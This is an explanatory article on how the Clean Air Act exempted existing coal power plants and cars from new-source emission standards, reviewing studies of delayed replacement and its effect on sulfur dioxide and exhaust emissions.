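# Clean Air Act grandfathering of existing power plants and its measured consequences

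## How the Clean Air Act came to exempt existing power plants

Congress first passed the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution in the United States, in 1963 and rewrote it in 1970. The 1970 version directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national emission limits for new factories and power plants, but left limits for existing ones to the states. Lawyers call this kind of exemption grandfathering. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to Jim Crow voting laws, in which states put up barriers to voting but exempted anyone whose grandfather had been a voter. Economists prefer a broader term, vintage-differentiated regulation, for any rule whose strictness depends on the age of what it covers. The usual worry about such rules is new-source bias, in which owners keep old equipment because the rules make only new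 equipment more expensive.

The exemption has drawn most attention in the case of coal-fired power plants and one pollutant, sulfur dioxide.

### Sulfur dioxide and the scrubber

Coal usually contains between 0.5 and 5% sulfur, with the highest shares in the Appalachian and Illinois basins. When coal burns in a boiler, each pound of sulfur combines with about a pound of oxygen and goes up the stack as two pounds of sulfur dioxide. A coal with 3% sulfur and a heat content of 12,000 British thermal units (BTU) per pound releases about 5 lb of sulfur dioxide per million BTU. A coal with 0.6% sulfur and the same heat content releases about 1 lb. Most federal limits for boilers are also in pounds per million BTU.

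Even short exposure to sulfur dioxide is associated with asthma and bronchitis. The larger harm probably comes later and further away, because the gas turns into fine sulfate particles as it drifts downwind. In *Struggling for Context*, a law professor's critical review of the standard history, Oren (2016) notes that such particles reach deep into the lungs and that local daily deaths rise and fall with their concentration. The particles also cause acid rain and haze. Little of this was settled in 1970. Experts still argued in the 1980s over whether Midwestern sulfur damaged the Northeast, and EPA concluded only in the late 1990s that it had the evidence to regulate fine particles. By 1990 coal-fired power plants emitted around 16 million tons of sulfur dioxide a year, 70% of the US total.

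A plant owner can cut sulfur dioxide emissions in two main ways. One is to buy coal with less sulfur. This can bring a boiler under 1.2 lb per million BTU without new equipment, but the coal often has to be shipped a long way. The other is to install a scrubber, which removes between 50 and 98% of the sulfur dioxide from the exhaust, depending on its type and how the operator runs it. Scrubbers also use corrosive chemicals and raise the fuel needed per unit of electricity by about 2%.

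Retrofitting pollution controls is expensive. EPA estimates from 2003, which Bialek and colleagues cite, put the capital cost for a 100-megawatt boiler at $25 million to $150 million, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run the equipment. William Bumpers, a lawyer who represented owners of old coal plants, gave a figure of $500 million for a 600-megawatt plant in a panel discussion published as *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016). That is roughly $830 per kilowatt, near the middle of EPA's range. Including the controls when a plant is built appears to be cheaper. *What's Old Is New* (Hsu, 2006) cites an estimate that a full set adds $150 million to the $600 million price of a new 600-megawatt plant, or $250 per kilowatt. These figures differ in date and in what they cover, so they give only a rough idea of how much extra a retrofit costs.

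### The 1970 Act and the states

In 1967 the Johnson administration asked Congress for federal emission standards covering new and existing sources, including power plants. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, who chaired the subcommittee on air pollution, opposed them and wanted the law to be based on the quality of the air people breathed. According to Oren, Muskie thought that a uniform limit would leave the air in the most polluted cities unhealthy, and that a limit based on available technology would give industry no reason to develop better technology.

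The 1970 Act largely followed that idea. EPA would set national air quality standards, meaning maximum concentrations of a pollutant in outdoor air, and each state would write a plan to bring areas that exceeded them into compliance within three years. How much an existing plant had to cut its emissions depended on the reduction needed to meet the standards locally. This was severe on paper, since the Senate committee wrote that existing sources should meet the standard or close.

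Congress set separate standards for new plants to keep companies from escaping strict limits by building where the air was still clean. Nixon administration witnesses told Congress that if limits depended only on local air quality, cities would give up on tough rules for fear of losing factories. Section 111 of the Act therefore created New Source Performance Standards (NSPS), which are uniform federal limits based on the best demonstrated technology. Existing plants could not be moved to areas with cleaner air, so on Oren's reading Congress saw no need for a technology standard for them and did not think it was granting an exemption. Leon Billings, Muskie's longtime aide, told Richard Revesz much the same. Revesz and Jack Lienke, whose book Oren was reviewing, call the exemption the Act's tragic flaw.

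Oren's account fits the record of 1970 well, though he also cites a less high-minded factor. Jennings Randolph, who chaired Muskie's full committee, and Harley Staggers, who chaired the House committee that handled the bill, were both from West Virginia. A federal mandate on existing coal plants would have had to get past both men.

EPA issued the first power plant standard in 1971. It covered boilers that could take in more than 73 megawatts of heat and whose construction began after August 17, 1971. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard for sulfur dioxide (SO2)* (2011) gives the limit for coal as 1.2 lb per million BTU. According to Potts's law review article *Trading Grandfathered Air*, an owner could usually comply by burning low-sulfur coal. At first, therefore, the standard affected new plants mainly by making their fuel more expensive than old plants' fuel.

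The states' regulation of existing plants went badly. Ohio, Indiana and Missouri, all coal states, wrote ambitious plans for their old plants. But after the 1973 oil embargo, Congress tried to push oil-burning plants back to coal, and many states dropped their targets. Utilities built tall stacks, which reduced pollution near the plants by sending it to the next state. Lienke adds that states often failed to enforce the limits they had written, and that when a state did sue over a missed deadline, courts tended to grant a new one. As a result, older plants could emit two to six times as much sulfur dioxide as the rules allowed a new one, according to *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (Biewald, White and colleagues, 1998), a study for the national association of state utility regulators.

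### The 1977 amendments and the scrubber requirement

Congress amended the Act in 1977 and did two separate things that later writers often run together.

It created New Source Review (NSR), a permit programme. Before building a large plant or making a major modification to an old one, the owner must get a permit that requires modern pollution controls. Courts have heard disputes for decades over what counts as a major modification. Where the air meets the national standards, the plant must use the "best available control technology". In a nonattainment area, where the air does not meet them, the plant must match the lowest achievable emission rate and obtain offsets, which are emission cuts from other sources. Potts notes that either level must be at least as strict as the performance standard for that type of plant. Permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496 days to obtain between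 2002 and 2014.

Congress also rewrote section 111 to require new plants to remove a percentage of their sulfur, whatever coal they burned. Oren traces this to the House, where high-sulfur coal producers feared that new plants would all burn low-sulfur coal from elsewhere. Environmentalists also backed the requirement. EPA issued the rule in 1979 for utility boilers whose construction began after September 18, 1978. eCFR's *Standards for sulfur dioxide (SO2)* keeps the ceiling of 1.2 lb per million BTU and adds a 90% reduction from what the coal would otherwise release, or 70% if the boiler's emissions are below 0.60 lb per million BTU.

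Under the new rule, a new plant burning the 3% coal described earlier had to cut emissions from 5 lb per million BTU to about 0.6 lb, or by 88%. One burning the 0.6% coal, which had met the 1971 limit without a scrubber, had to cut them from 1 lb to 0.3 lb. No ordinary coal could meet the new requirements by itself, so the rule effectively required scrubbers at new plants. Owners of old plants could still comply cheaply through their choice of fuel.

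The 1970 Act drew the line between old and new plants, but most of the difference in their costs came from the percentage rule. Oren grants that the exemption almost certainly prolonged the lives of old plants, mainly because new ones needed scrubbers. He thinks it unfair to expect Muskie to have foreseen scrubbers, since industry was still calling the technology infeasible in 1970.

Legally, the percentage requirement is a performance standard. It appears in subpart Da of Part 60 of the federal code, which is titled "Standards of Performance for New Stationary Sources". Some economists treat it as part of New Source Review (NSR). Bialek and colleagues do so in their working paper, and the abstract of the journal version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), also attributes the costly sulfur requirements to NSR. The label hardly matters for a large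 utility boiler begun in 1985, which faced both the performance standard and NSR, but it does matter for drawing policy lessons. An "effect of NSR" estimated this way combines the effects of the permit, the offsets and the scrubber, and repealing the permit programme alone would leave the scrubber requirement in place.

"Exempt" also comes in degrees, because each tightening of the standard left the previous generation of plants where it was. For a newly built coal-fired utility boiler, the federal performance standards run as follows:

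| Construction began | Sulfur dioxide standard |
|---|---|
| By August 17, 1971 | None; state limits only |
| After that, to September 18, 1978 | 1.2 lb per million BTU |
| After that, to February 28, 2005 | 1.2 lb per million BTU and 90% removal, or 70% removal with emissions under 0.60 lb |
| After that, to May 3, 2011 | 95% removal, or 1.4 lb per megawatt-hour of gross output |
| After May 3, 2011 | 97% removal, or 1.0 lb per megawatt-hour of gross output |

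A boiler from 1975 is subject to the first emission limit but exempt from the scrubber requirement. Studies differ on whether they count such a boiler as grandfathered.

### What Congress expected

The usual account is that Congress exempted old plants because it expected them to close soon. According to Revesz, the working assumption was that plants had a useful life of about 30 years, and many were already close to that age. The best-known evidence is a remark by Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, who said that most of the roughly 200 coal plants then more than twenty years old would be "phased out of operation in the next 5 to 20 years".

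Biewald and colleagues found little evidence in the legislation itself of the original assumptions about when existing plants would be replaced, so they relied on interviews. Thomas Jorling, minority counsel to the Senate committee in 1970, recalled an implicit assumption that plants would be replaced within a normal operating life. David Hawkins, an environmental lawyer who helped shape the 1977 amendments, agreed. By 1982, however, the Congressional Budget Office put the usual life of an electric plant at 50 years and expected no sharp fall in utility emissions until after 2010.

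Over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, when all of them were more than 40 years old. Revesz and Lienke report in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, that in 2012 more than three-quarters of the whole coal fleet's capacity had been in service for over 30 years, and close to 20% for over 50.

The 30-year expectation was wrong, but these numbers do not establish that the exemption was the cause. By the Budget Office's figure of 50 years, a boiler from 1970 would still have had two years left in 2018 under any law. Other things also kept coal plants open. Utilities in 1970 expected nuclear power to take over, and as late as 1979 EPA expected nuclear capacity to more than double between 1985 and 1995. That expansion stalled amid the controversies of the 1970s, above all the Three Mile Island accident. Measuring the exemption's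 own effect requires comparing exempt plants with regulated ones, or modeling what owners would otherwise have done.

### The case for exempting old plants, and the politics

The economic argument for exempting existing plants starts with the cost of retrofits. Engineers can design a new plant around a scrubber, whereas an old plant may need expensive rebuilding to fit one and has fewer years left to recover the cost. Bumpers goes further, arguing that requiring controls on every major source in 1970 would have been ruinous, and partly pointless because many uncontrolled plants neither caused nor contributed to a violation of the air quality standards. His claim that some controls would have been pointless depends heavily on those standards being protective, and he acknowledges that they have been tightened repeatedly since.

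Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, accepts that controlling pollution is often cheaper at a new plant than at an old one, but calls this a short-term view because the exemption changes how long old plants last. Revesz and Lienke similarly argue that the saving from exempting an old plant shrinks as the plant wears out and control equipment gets cheaper, so a permanent exemption is much harder to defend than a temporary one.

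The second argument is that owners relied on the rules in force when they built their plants, so it seems unfair to change those rules later. Hsu reports this as the reasoning behind the 1977 exemption, along with a fear that sudden change would discourage investment. The standard reply, which Biewald and colleagues summarize from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, is that investors bear the risk that demand will fall or technology will change, and the risk of a new law is no different. If the government always protects them from that risk, they have no reason to anticipate new laws. Even if the reliance argument is persuasive, it may not justify a permanent exemption. Biewald and colleagues would end the exemption once the owner has recovered the original investment. By their count, a third of the coal plants operating in 1996 were built before 1960.

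Politics also helps explain the exemption. Stavins argues that established firms might want strict rules if the strictest ones apply to others. A pollution standard can restrict output and raise prices, which benefits existing firms as long as new competitors cannot enter the market and share the profit. Tougher limits for new plants keep newcomers out. In Hsu's 600-megawatt example, exempt status is worth at least $150 million, and a firm will spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists to keep it. Legislators also have reason to favor existing plants, whose owners and workers vote and know exactly what a new rule would cost them, while unbuilt plants have no constituents. Stavins adds that environmental groups often go along because a strict standard for new sources looks like progress.

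Defenders of the exemption argue that the Clean Air Act could not have passed without it. In response, Revesz and Lienke point to the Clean Water Act of 1972, which did set federal standards for existing factories. It gave those factories five years to meet a fairly lax limit and another six to meet one nearly as strict as the limit for new factories. Revesz and Lienke would have accepted a similar approach for air, or an exemption that expired when a plant turned 30.

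Oren doubts that the Clean Water Act proves much, because a federal permit programme for existing water polluters was already in place when it passed. He also notes that in the same statute, Congress ordered EPA in 1972 to set standards for the cooling-water intakes of power plants, which kill large numbers of fish, and EPA did not issue them until 2004. The Act does weaken the claim that Congress could never have regulated existing plants, but EPA might also have taken decades to carry out a 1970 mandate for coal boilers. That is a reason for caution about any estimate that assumes a rule for all plants would have taken full effect at once.

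### Three meanings of "raised emissions"

Critics of the exemption often say that it raised emissions. That claim is incomplete without a stated alternative to compare the exemption with, and there are at least three possible ones.

An equal-rule comparison estimates what emissions would have been if old and new plants had faced the same standard. A no-rule comparison estimates emissions with no standard. A stringency comparison keeps the exemption and estimates what would have happened under a somewhat stricter or looser standard for new plants.

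In a hypothetical example, a utility needs ten boilers. An old boiler emits 10 units of pollution a year. A new one emits 6 if no rule applies, 3 under a loose standard and 1 under a strict one. A stricter standard makes new boilers more expensive, so the utility replaces fewer old ones by a given date.

| Rule | Old boilers | New boilers | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 at 10 units | 4 at 6 units | 84 |
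| Strict, old boilers exempt | 8 at 10 units | 2 at 1 unit | 82 |
| Loose, old boilers exempt | 7 at 10 units | 3 at 3 units | 79 |
| Strict, for every boiler | – | 10 at 1 unit, new or retrofitted | 10 |

Here the strict rule with its exemption does far worse than an equal rule, slightly worse than a looser standard, and slightly better than no rule. The advantage over no rule depends on how many old boilers the utility replaces. If it had replaced one instead of two, the total would be 91 units, and the rule would have increased pollution. The advantage also depends on the date. Once every old boiler has worn out, the strict rule gives 10 units and no rule gives 60. Stavins warns that because power plants last so long, the "short term" in which the perverse result can hold may be very long.

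The literature contains all three comparisons. Biewald and colleagues made the equal-rule comparison for 1996. They estimated that holding the whole coal fleet to the new-plant level, with trading between plants, would have removed 75% of its sulfur dioxide, or 7.3 million tons a year. Their estimate doesn't measure whether the country was worse off than it would have been without the Act. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of coal plants under New Source Review, raises the possibility that such a programme may increase pollution in the short run compared with no rule. In the theory that Stavins surveys, tightening the standard for new plants can also raise total emissions for a time, which is the stringency comparison. Later findings on cars and power plants differ mainly because the studies don't all make the same one of these three comparisons.

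## New-car emission standards and the decision to keep an old machine

Federal limits on car exhaust apply to new cars and exempt most cars already on the road, much as the Clean Air Act did with power plants. A 1965 law led to the first national limits, which covered 1968 models, and the 1970 Act greatly expanded them. Owners of older cars did not have to add equipment. California tried to require such additions in the 1960s, but Stavins notes that car owners fought the requirement and won.

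The limits for new cars tightened quickly. The table shows some of the passenger-car limits by model year, in grams per mile, from *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023).

| Model years | Carbon monoxide | Hydrocarbons | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1968 (no limit, estimated emissions) | 90 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| 1968–71 | 34 | 4.1 | No limit |
| 1975–76 | 15 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
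| 1980 | 7.0 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| 1981–83 | 3.4 | 0.41 | 1.0 |

By the mid-1970s nearly every new car needed a catalytic converter, which passes the exhaust over precious metals that turn the pollutants into harmless gases. The converters made new cars more expensive to build. Economists wanted to know how many people would keep their old cars longer as a result, and whether the extra pollution from those cars would cancel the gain from cleaner new ones.

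### When an owner replaces a machine

Stavins starts from a general model of replacement in which a firm's machines cost more to maintain as they age. The firm has to decide whether to buy a new machine and when to retire an old one.

The firm buys a machine only if the machine's revenue, after maintenance, will at least cover its price over its lifetime. Let NR be the yearly revenue before maintenance, C(t) the cost of maintaining a machine of age t, r the interest rate, M the price and T the age at retirement. The condition is then

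∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

where the term e^(−rt) gives less weight to money earned later.

When a firm should retire a machine depends on what it could earn by starting again with a new one. If Π is the present value of the profit from an endless series of machines, the firm should retire each one when its yearly earnings, NR − C(T), fall to rΠ. In a competitive industry, new firms enter until Π is zero. The rule then becomes C(T) = NR, so an owner runs a machine until maintenance costs equal revenue.

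An emission standard that covers only new machines raises M, so NR has to rise before anyone will buy a new machine. In practice, this means that customers pay more. Owners of old machines also receive the higher NR, so they can afford more maintenance and retire their machines later, even though the machines themselves have not changed. Stavins adds that owners also have reason to spend more on upkeep throughout a machine's life, which would lengthen the delay.

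### A worked example

In this invented example, the interest rate is zero, and maintenance costs nothing at first and rises by 1 a year, so a machine of age t costs t a year to maintain. The owner retires it at age T, when maintenance equals revenue, so NR = T. Yearly earnings start at T and fall steadily to zero over T years, for a lifetime total of T²/2. Setting that total equal to the price M gives T = √(2M).

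A machine that costs 800 therefore lasts 40 years. If a new standard requires a control device costing 200, the price of a new machine rises to 1,000, and every machine, old or new, lasts 44.7 years. The device adds 25% to the price, as the controls do in Hsu's coal-plant example.

The standard could also cover old machines, with the device again costing 200 to fit. A machine with n years left will earn n²/2 before it retires, so the device is worth buying only if n is at least 20. Owners would immediately close every machine older than about 24.7 years, which is 38% of a fleet with equal numbers of machines at each age up to 40. Applying the same standard to old and new machines can therefore be very disruptive, even when retrofitting an old machine costs no more than equipping a new one.

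In this example, an old machine emits 4 units of pollution a year, a new one without the device emits 3, and a new one with it emits 1. The table covers one machine that is 40 years old when the rule takes effect.

| Rule | Owner replaces it | Emissions over the first 4.7 years | Yearly emissions after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | 14.2 | 3 |
| Controls on new machines only | After 4.7 years | 18.9 | 1 |
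| Controls on all machines | At once | 4.7 | 1 |

Compared with no rule, the exemption adds 4.7 units during the delay. The replacement then saves 2 units a year, which offsets the increase in about 2.4 years. Compared with an equal rule, the exemption adds 14.2 units, and this increase is never offset because the new machine is the same in both cases.

The period of higher emissions lasts longer for a whole fleet, because more machines reach age 40 every year and stay in service. With 40 machines, one of each age, yearly emissions would remain above the no-rule level for about seven years. Total emissions since the start of the rule would match the no-rule total after about eleven years.

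The extra pollution compared with no rule depends on new machines being cleaner than old ones even without the device. If an uncontrolled new machine also emitted 4 units, keeping the old one would add nothing, and the rule would be ahead as soon as the first controlled machine entered service. More generally, the time needed to make good the loss on one machine is

delay × (old − uncontrolled new) ÷ (uncontrolled new − controlled new)

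where the terms in brackets are yearly emissions.

Tightening an existing standard can give a worse result than introducing one. Suppose a better device halves a new machine's emissions from 1 to 0.5 units a year but raises its price from 1,000 to 1,200. Owners then keep their old machines for 49 years, 4.3 years longer than under the existing standard. During the added delay, each old machine emits 4 units a year instead of the 1 that a new machine would have emitted under that standard, or about 12.8 extra units in total. The better device saves only half a unit a year, so it takes almost 26 years to offset them.

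### The 1981 car standards

Car owners usually decide whether to keep or scrap a car when something breaks. Stavins gives a rule from a 1982 paper by the economist Howard Gruenspecht, in which an owner scraps a car if the repair would cost more than the car's price in working order minus its scrap value. A car that would sell for $1,000 in working order or $100 as scrap gains only $900 from being repaired, so its owner would scrap it rather than pay $950 to fix it. If new cars become more expensive, some buyers turn to used ones and push up their price. If the same car would then sell for $1,100 in working order, the repair would add $1,000 and be worth doing.

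Gruenspecht applied this to the standards for 1981 models, which roughly halved the limits for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. He used past data to estimate how strongly new-car sales and scrappage respond to prices. He combined this with a separate estimate of how much the 1981 standards added to the cost of a car to calculate how many fewer old cars people would scrap. He then calculated the emissions of the resulting fleet.

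According to Stavins, the standards reduced new-car sales by 2 to 5% over the first five years. Compared with a baseline without the standards, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions were lower throughout. Within six years all three were below the baseline, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5% below it and hydrocarbons 15%.

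Gruenspecht's paper appeared in May 1982, when the 1981 models had been on the road for little more than a year. The price responses came from data, but the emissions figures for years after 1982, including 1990, can only be projections. Stavins describes both as findings about what happened. The projections also depend on how much of the added cost carmakers passed on to buyers. If they absorbed part of it, people would have kept their old cars for less time than Gruenspecht calculated.

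Slower replacement explains a temporary increase in hydrocarbon emissions but not the later 15% fall, because the limit was 0.41 grams per mile in both 1980 and 1981. Equipment installed to reduce carbon monoxide may have removed hydrocarbons too, since palladium is the main catalyst for removing both. The baseline may instead have been an earlier, looser standard. Stavins's summary doesn't show whether either explanation is right, so the carbon monoxide figures are safer to rely on.

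The choice of baseline also affects what can be concluded about the exemption. New cars already had to meet the 1980 limits, so Gruenspecht was probably comparing the 1981 standards with those looser limits, not with having no standards at all. Largely because of earlier federal standards, a 1980 car was far cleaner than one from the 1960s, so keeping an old car on the road caused much more pollution than replacing it. Without any standards, the replacement would have been much dirtier, and keeping the old car would have mattered less. The 1981 standards could therefore raise carbon monoxide emissions for four years even if car regulation as a whole had reduced them substantially.

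### Later evidence on cars

Economists now call this response the Gruenspecht effect, and later work has measured it more directly. *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2015) estimates how scrappage responds to a used car's value, using changes in gasoline prices, which affect the values of efficient and inefficient cars differently. The elasticity was −0.7, so a 10% rise in used-car values reduces the scrappage rate by about 7%. Jacobsen and van Benthem then applied this result to fuel-economy standards, which are separate from emission standards but also apply to new cars. They estimated that 13 to 16% of the expected fuel savings disappeared because people kept older cars.

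Over the longer run, exhaust standards have greatly reduced emissions from new vehicles. Jacobsen and colleagues assembled emission tests for nearly every type of new car sold since 1972, along with 65 million test records for used ones. Average carbon monoxide from a new vehicle fell from 83 grams per mile in the 1960s to 0.5 in 2020, and emissions of all three pollutants per mile fell by more than 99%. The researchers compared vehicles sold in California, which sets its own tighter standards, with those sold elsewhere, and cars with light trucks, which faced different limits. From these comparisons, they attribute between half and all of the decline to the standards. Engineers and regulators they interviewed saw no other reason for carmakers to clean up exhaust, since doing so does not make a car better to drive.

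If those engineers are right, the car standards compare well with having no rule, even in the early years. An unregulated new car in 1968 would have been about as dirty as the old one it replaced. Tests on cars built before the standards also showed no clear increase in emissions with age, because those cars had no control equipment to wear out. Delaying the replacement of an old car would therefore have added very little pollution.

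New-car standards compare less favorably with a rule that treats new and old cars equally. Cars more than 10 to 15 years old account for most of the pollution in a given year, and exhaust standards hardly affect them. About 10% of US counties run inspection programmes that require used cars to pass an emissions test, but elsewhere an owner has little reason to repair a failing catalytic converter. Stavins lists this among the objections in a 1986 book on car regulation by Crandall, Gruenspecht, Keeler and Lave, who also point out that when cleaner air depends on people buying new cars, a drop in sales for any reason slows progress.

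Dill reports in *Scrapping Old Cars* that the share of cars aged 15 or more rose from 3% in 1970 to 16% in 2001. The standards may have contributed, but Dill gives other reasons: cars last longer, and households that once traded in the old car now often keep it as a second one. The ageing of the fleet is therefore poor evidence of the size of the Gruenspecht effect.

Gruenspecht later applied the argument to California's requirement that a share of new cars run on batteries. *Zero Emissions Vehicles*, an article in the magazine Resources, cites state estimates from around 2000 that an electric car cost $8,000 to $20,000 more to produce than a conventional one. Carmakers would have to sell the electric cars at a loss and recover the money by charging more for the others. By Gruenspecht's calculation, which Stavins summarizes, new-car purchases would fall by 2 to 3%, and the extra pollution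 from older cars would more than cancel the small reduction from the electric ones. This too was a forecast, and it depended heavily on the high cost of batteries at the time. By raising the price of new cars, the requirement gave owners the same reason to delay replacing old ones, although it did not exempt old cars from a limit in the usual sense.

### Paying owners to scrap old cars

Gruenspecht also considered paying $250 to anyone who scrapped a 15-year-old car. He found that this would reduce pollution below the level expected either with the 1981 standards or without them. The payment directly encourages owners to scrap old cars, whereas standards for new cars make old ones more valuable to keep driving.

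Later work on paying owners to scrap old cars is less encouraging. In *Fleet Turnover and Old Car Scrap Policies*, Alberini, Harrington and McConnell (1998) simulated a fleet of 1,000 cars resembling California's. They estimated how much owners valued their cars from surveys in Delaware, where a programme had paid people to give up old vehicles, and assumed that each owner would choose the cheapest option. They found that payments alone were unlikely to reduce emissions much, but could be worthwhile alongside inspections that forced owners to repair or scrap polluting cars.

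The first people to accept payment for scrapping a car tend to own cars in poor condition, many of which would have been scrapped soon anyway. Payments large enough to attract better cars make the scheme expensive. A big programme would also raise used-car prices by removing many cars from the market. At the time of the study, typical payments were $500 to $1,000. In 1994, California planned to scrap 75,000 vehicles a year for ten years at up to $1,000 each, but four years later it had not secured the funding.

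A charge for keeping a dirty car gives the owner a similar incentive without the public cost. In a model by Jacobsen and colleagues, annual registration fees based on the pollution from each type and age of vehicle would bring benefits of around $300 billion, mainly because owners would scrap nearly all cars aged 25 or more. Charging the fees only on new cars would make matters worse, for the reason Gruenspecht identified. Actual fees in the United States tend to be higher for newer, cleaner cars, so they add to the problem. Higher fees on old cars would fall mostly on poorer households, which drive most of them, although people in poorer areas also breathe more of the pollution.

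The same model, which allows for people keeping old cars longer, puts the benefits of the standards in force from 2004 to 2016 at 10 to 15 times their cost. Introducing those standards a year earlier would have been worth another $20 to $30 billion. The temporary increase in carbon monoxide that Gruenspecht described is therefore a poor guide to every later tightening of the standards.

### When the delay does serious harm

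Stavins suggests several conditions under which a rule of this kind is most likely to cause trouble. He proposes them for further research and does not quantify them, but the worked example gives an idea of their effect.

The first is that the equipment lasts a long time. In the example, a 25% increase in price extends any machine's life by about 12%, which adds 4.7 years to a 40-year life but only 1.2 years to a 10-year life. The time needed to offset the extra pollution shrinks in the same proportion. Cars wear out fairly quickly, so even a real increase in emissions ends within a few years. Stavins adds that the average life of a car nearly doubled in the 25 years before he wrote, which may have made the effect on cars more severe. The size of the price increase also matters. A device that added 5% to the price instead of 25% would keep the 40-year machine in service for only one more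 year.

Serious harm is also more likely when new equipment would have been much cleaner even without the rule. If an uncontrolled new machine emitted 2 units a year instead of 3, the delay would add 9.4 units of emissions compared with no rule, and the device would then cut only 1 unit a year. Offsetting the added emissions would take 9.4 years instead of 2.4.

Some equipment pollutes more as it ages. If the old machine averaged 5 units a year during its extra 4.7 years, making up the loss would take twice as long. Cars built with catalytic converters pollute more with age because the converters lose effectiveness as their metals wear or sulfur from the fuel coats them. The early exhaust standards therefore produced cars that were much cleaner when new but more likely to deteriorate, and later standards gave their owners a reason to keep them.

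Market structure can also affect the decision to keep an old machine, because an owner may not bear the cost of a new one. For much of the twentieth century, state commissions set the prices of US electric utilities and usually let them recover the cost of pollution controls from customers, so expensive controls gave them less reason to delay building new plants. Stavins presumes that power companies became more sensitive to these costs after some states opened their electricity markets to competition, and that the exemption for old plants therefore did more harm.

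## Power plants under the first new-plant standards, 1969 to 1995

Coal plants last a long time, which is one of the conditions under which Stavins expects an exemption to do serious harm. It is less certain that a new plant would have been much cleaner without regulation, at least for sulfur dioxide, because those emissions depend mainly on the coal burned. Old and new boilers that burn the same coal without scrubbers release almost the same amount of sulfur dioxide per unit of heat. New boilers are also only slightly more efficient. Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, reports average efficiencies of 86.4% for the newest tenth of boilers in his data and 84.0% for the oldest tenth.

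If uncontrolled boilers differ so little, owners could have kept old plants running for many extra years without raising emissions above what they would have been with no rule. Emissions would still have been far higher than if old plants had had to meet the new-plant standard.

### Slower replacement and its effect on pollution

According to Stavins, Maloney and Brady (1988), in *Capital Turnover and Marketable Pollution Rights*, found that stricter air quality regulation was associated with less investment in new plants. This held over time and across their sample at a given time, after they controlled for other influences. They then examined the link between regulation and sulfur dioxide, and concluded that regulation had delayed the retirement of old plants and that "this delay has been detrimental to the improvement of the environment".

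Stavins's account comes closest to comparing stricter regulation with looser regulation. Its conclusion is consistent with falling emissions, because a delay can slow their decline without reversing it. The account does not include an estimate of what emissions would have been without regulation.

A library record for Maloney and Brady lists the study period as 1974 to 1979. If that is right, the scrubber requirement can directly explain little of the delay, since it covered only boilers begun after September 1978. But Congress had adopted the percentage requirement in 1977, so some utilities may have delayed because they expected the scrubber requirement.

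*Political Limits of the Market for "BAT Medallions"*, a later article by Brady, Maloney and Abbott, attributes most emissions to old plants and dirtier fuels. They argue that tradable pollution permits would encourage owners to close those plants and switch to cleaner fuels. But age and fuel are separate causes. A utility can burn cleaner coal in an old boiler, and closing the boiler does little to reduce sulfur emissions if its replacement burns the same coal without a scrubber.

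Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, tested separately whether regulation made capital older and whether older capital raised emissions, using data on 44 privately owned utilities between 1969 and 1983. They found that regulation increased the average age of the utilities' capital by 3.29 years, or 24.6%, which implies an increase from about 13 years to nearly 17. But older capital had no statistically significant effect on sulfur dioxide emissions. Without regulation, the utilities would have emitted 3.79 more tons per million kilowatt-hours, an increase of 34.6%, which implies nearly 15 tons instead of about 11.

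These results confirm the delay. They contradict the claim that regulation raised emissions above what they would have been with no rule, but are consistent with the claim that emissions were higher than they would have been under a rule that treated new and existing plants equally.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what emissions would have been if every plant had faced the same limit. A steam plant of the period turned about a third of the heat in its fuel into electricity, so it needed a little over 10,000 million BTU to generate a million kilowatt-hours. At the 1971 limit of 1.2 lb per million BTU, it would have emitted about 6 tons of sulfur dioxide. Utilities actually emitted 11 tons, so holding every plant to that limit would have reduced emissions by 40% or more. At 0.6 lb per million BTU, roughly what the 1979 rule required of a plant burning 3% sulfur coal, the total would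 have been about 3 tons. Even if emissions were a quarter lower than they would have been with no rule, they were still nearly twice what the 1971 limit would have allowed if applied to every plant, and more than three times what the 1979 rule would have allowed.

### What "regulation" included

The 34.6% figure does not isolate the effect of the federal standard for new plants, because states were also limiting emissions from old ones. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (Clay, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites an EPA count from 1975 in which 261 of the country's 394 coal plants were complying with state limits or clean-up schedules. Power plants' sulfur oxide emissions fell from 15.4 million tons in 1970 to 13.6 million in 1974. Few plants subject to the 1971 federal standard could have opened by then, so most of that reduction probably came from existing plants.

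Nelson and colleagues' finding on age is evidence against the argument that the new-plant standard by itself raised emissions while state limits reduced them by more. Delaying a plant's replacement adds pollution only if the replacement would have been cleaner.

A sample of 44 utilities could miss a small effect of age, but later data suggest that the effect was small. Heutel compared coal boilers of different ages, controlling for scrubbers and low-sulfur coal. In his main estimate, a 10% increase in age went with a 1.4% increase in emissions per unit of heat. At that rate, the 24.6% increase in age that Nelson and colleagues found would have raised emissions by about 3%. His other estimates imply increases of 1 to 7%, well below the 34.6% difference that Nelson and colleagues attribute to regulation.

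Stavins offers a possible reason for the weak effect of age. He cites a 1987 study by the economists Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee, which found that the fuel efficiency of new coal plants improved through the 1960s but stopped improving in the 1970s. Some new units may have been less efficient than earlier ones. A utility that kept a plant from the late 1960s instead of replacing it would therefore have burned little or no extra coal.

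### Which plants utilities chose to run

The exemption can also affect how much each existing plant runs. A utility normally runs the plants that are cheapest to run first and adds more expensive ones as demand rises. According to Stavins, the scrubbed coal plants built after the 1977 amendments cost more to run than many older plants without scrubbers.

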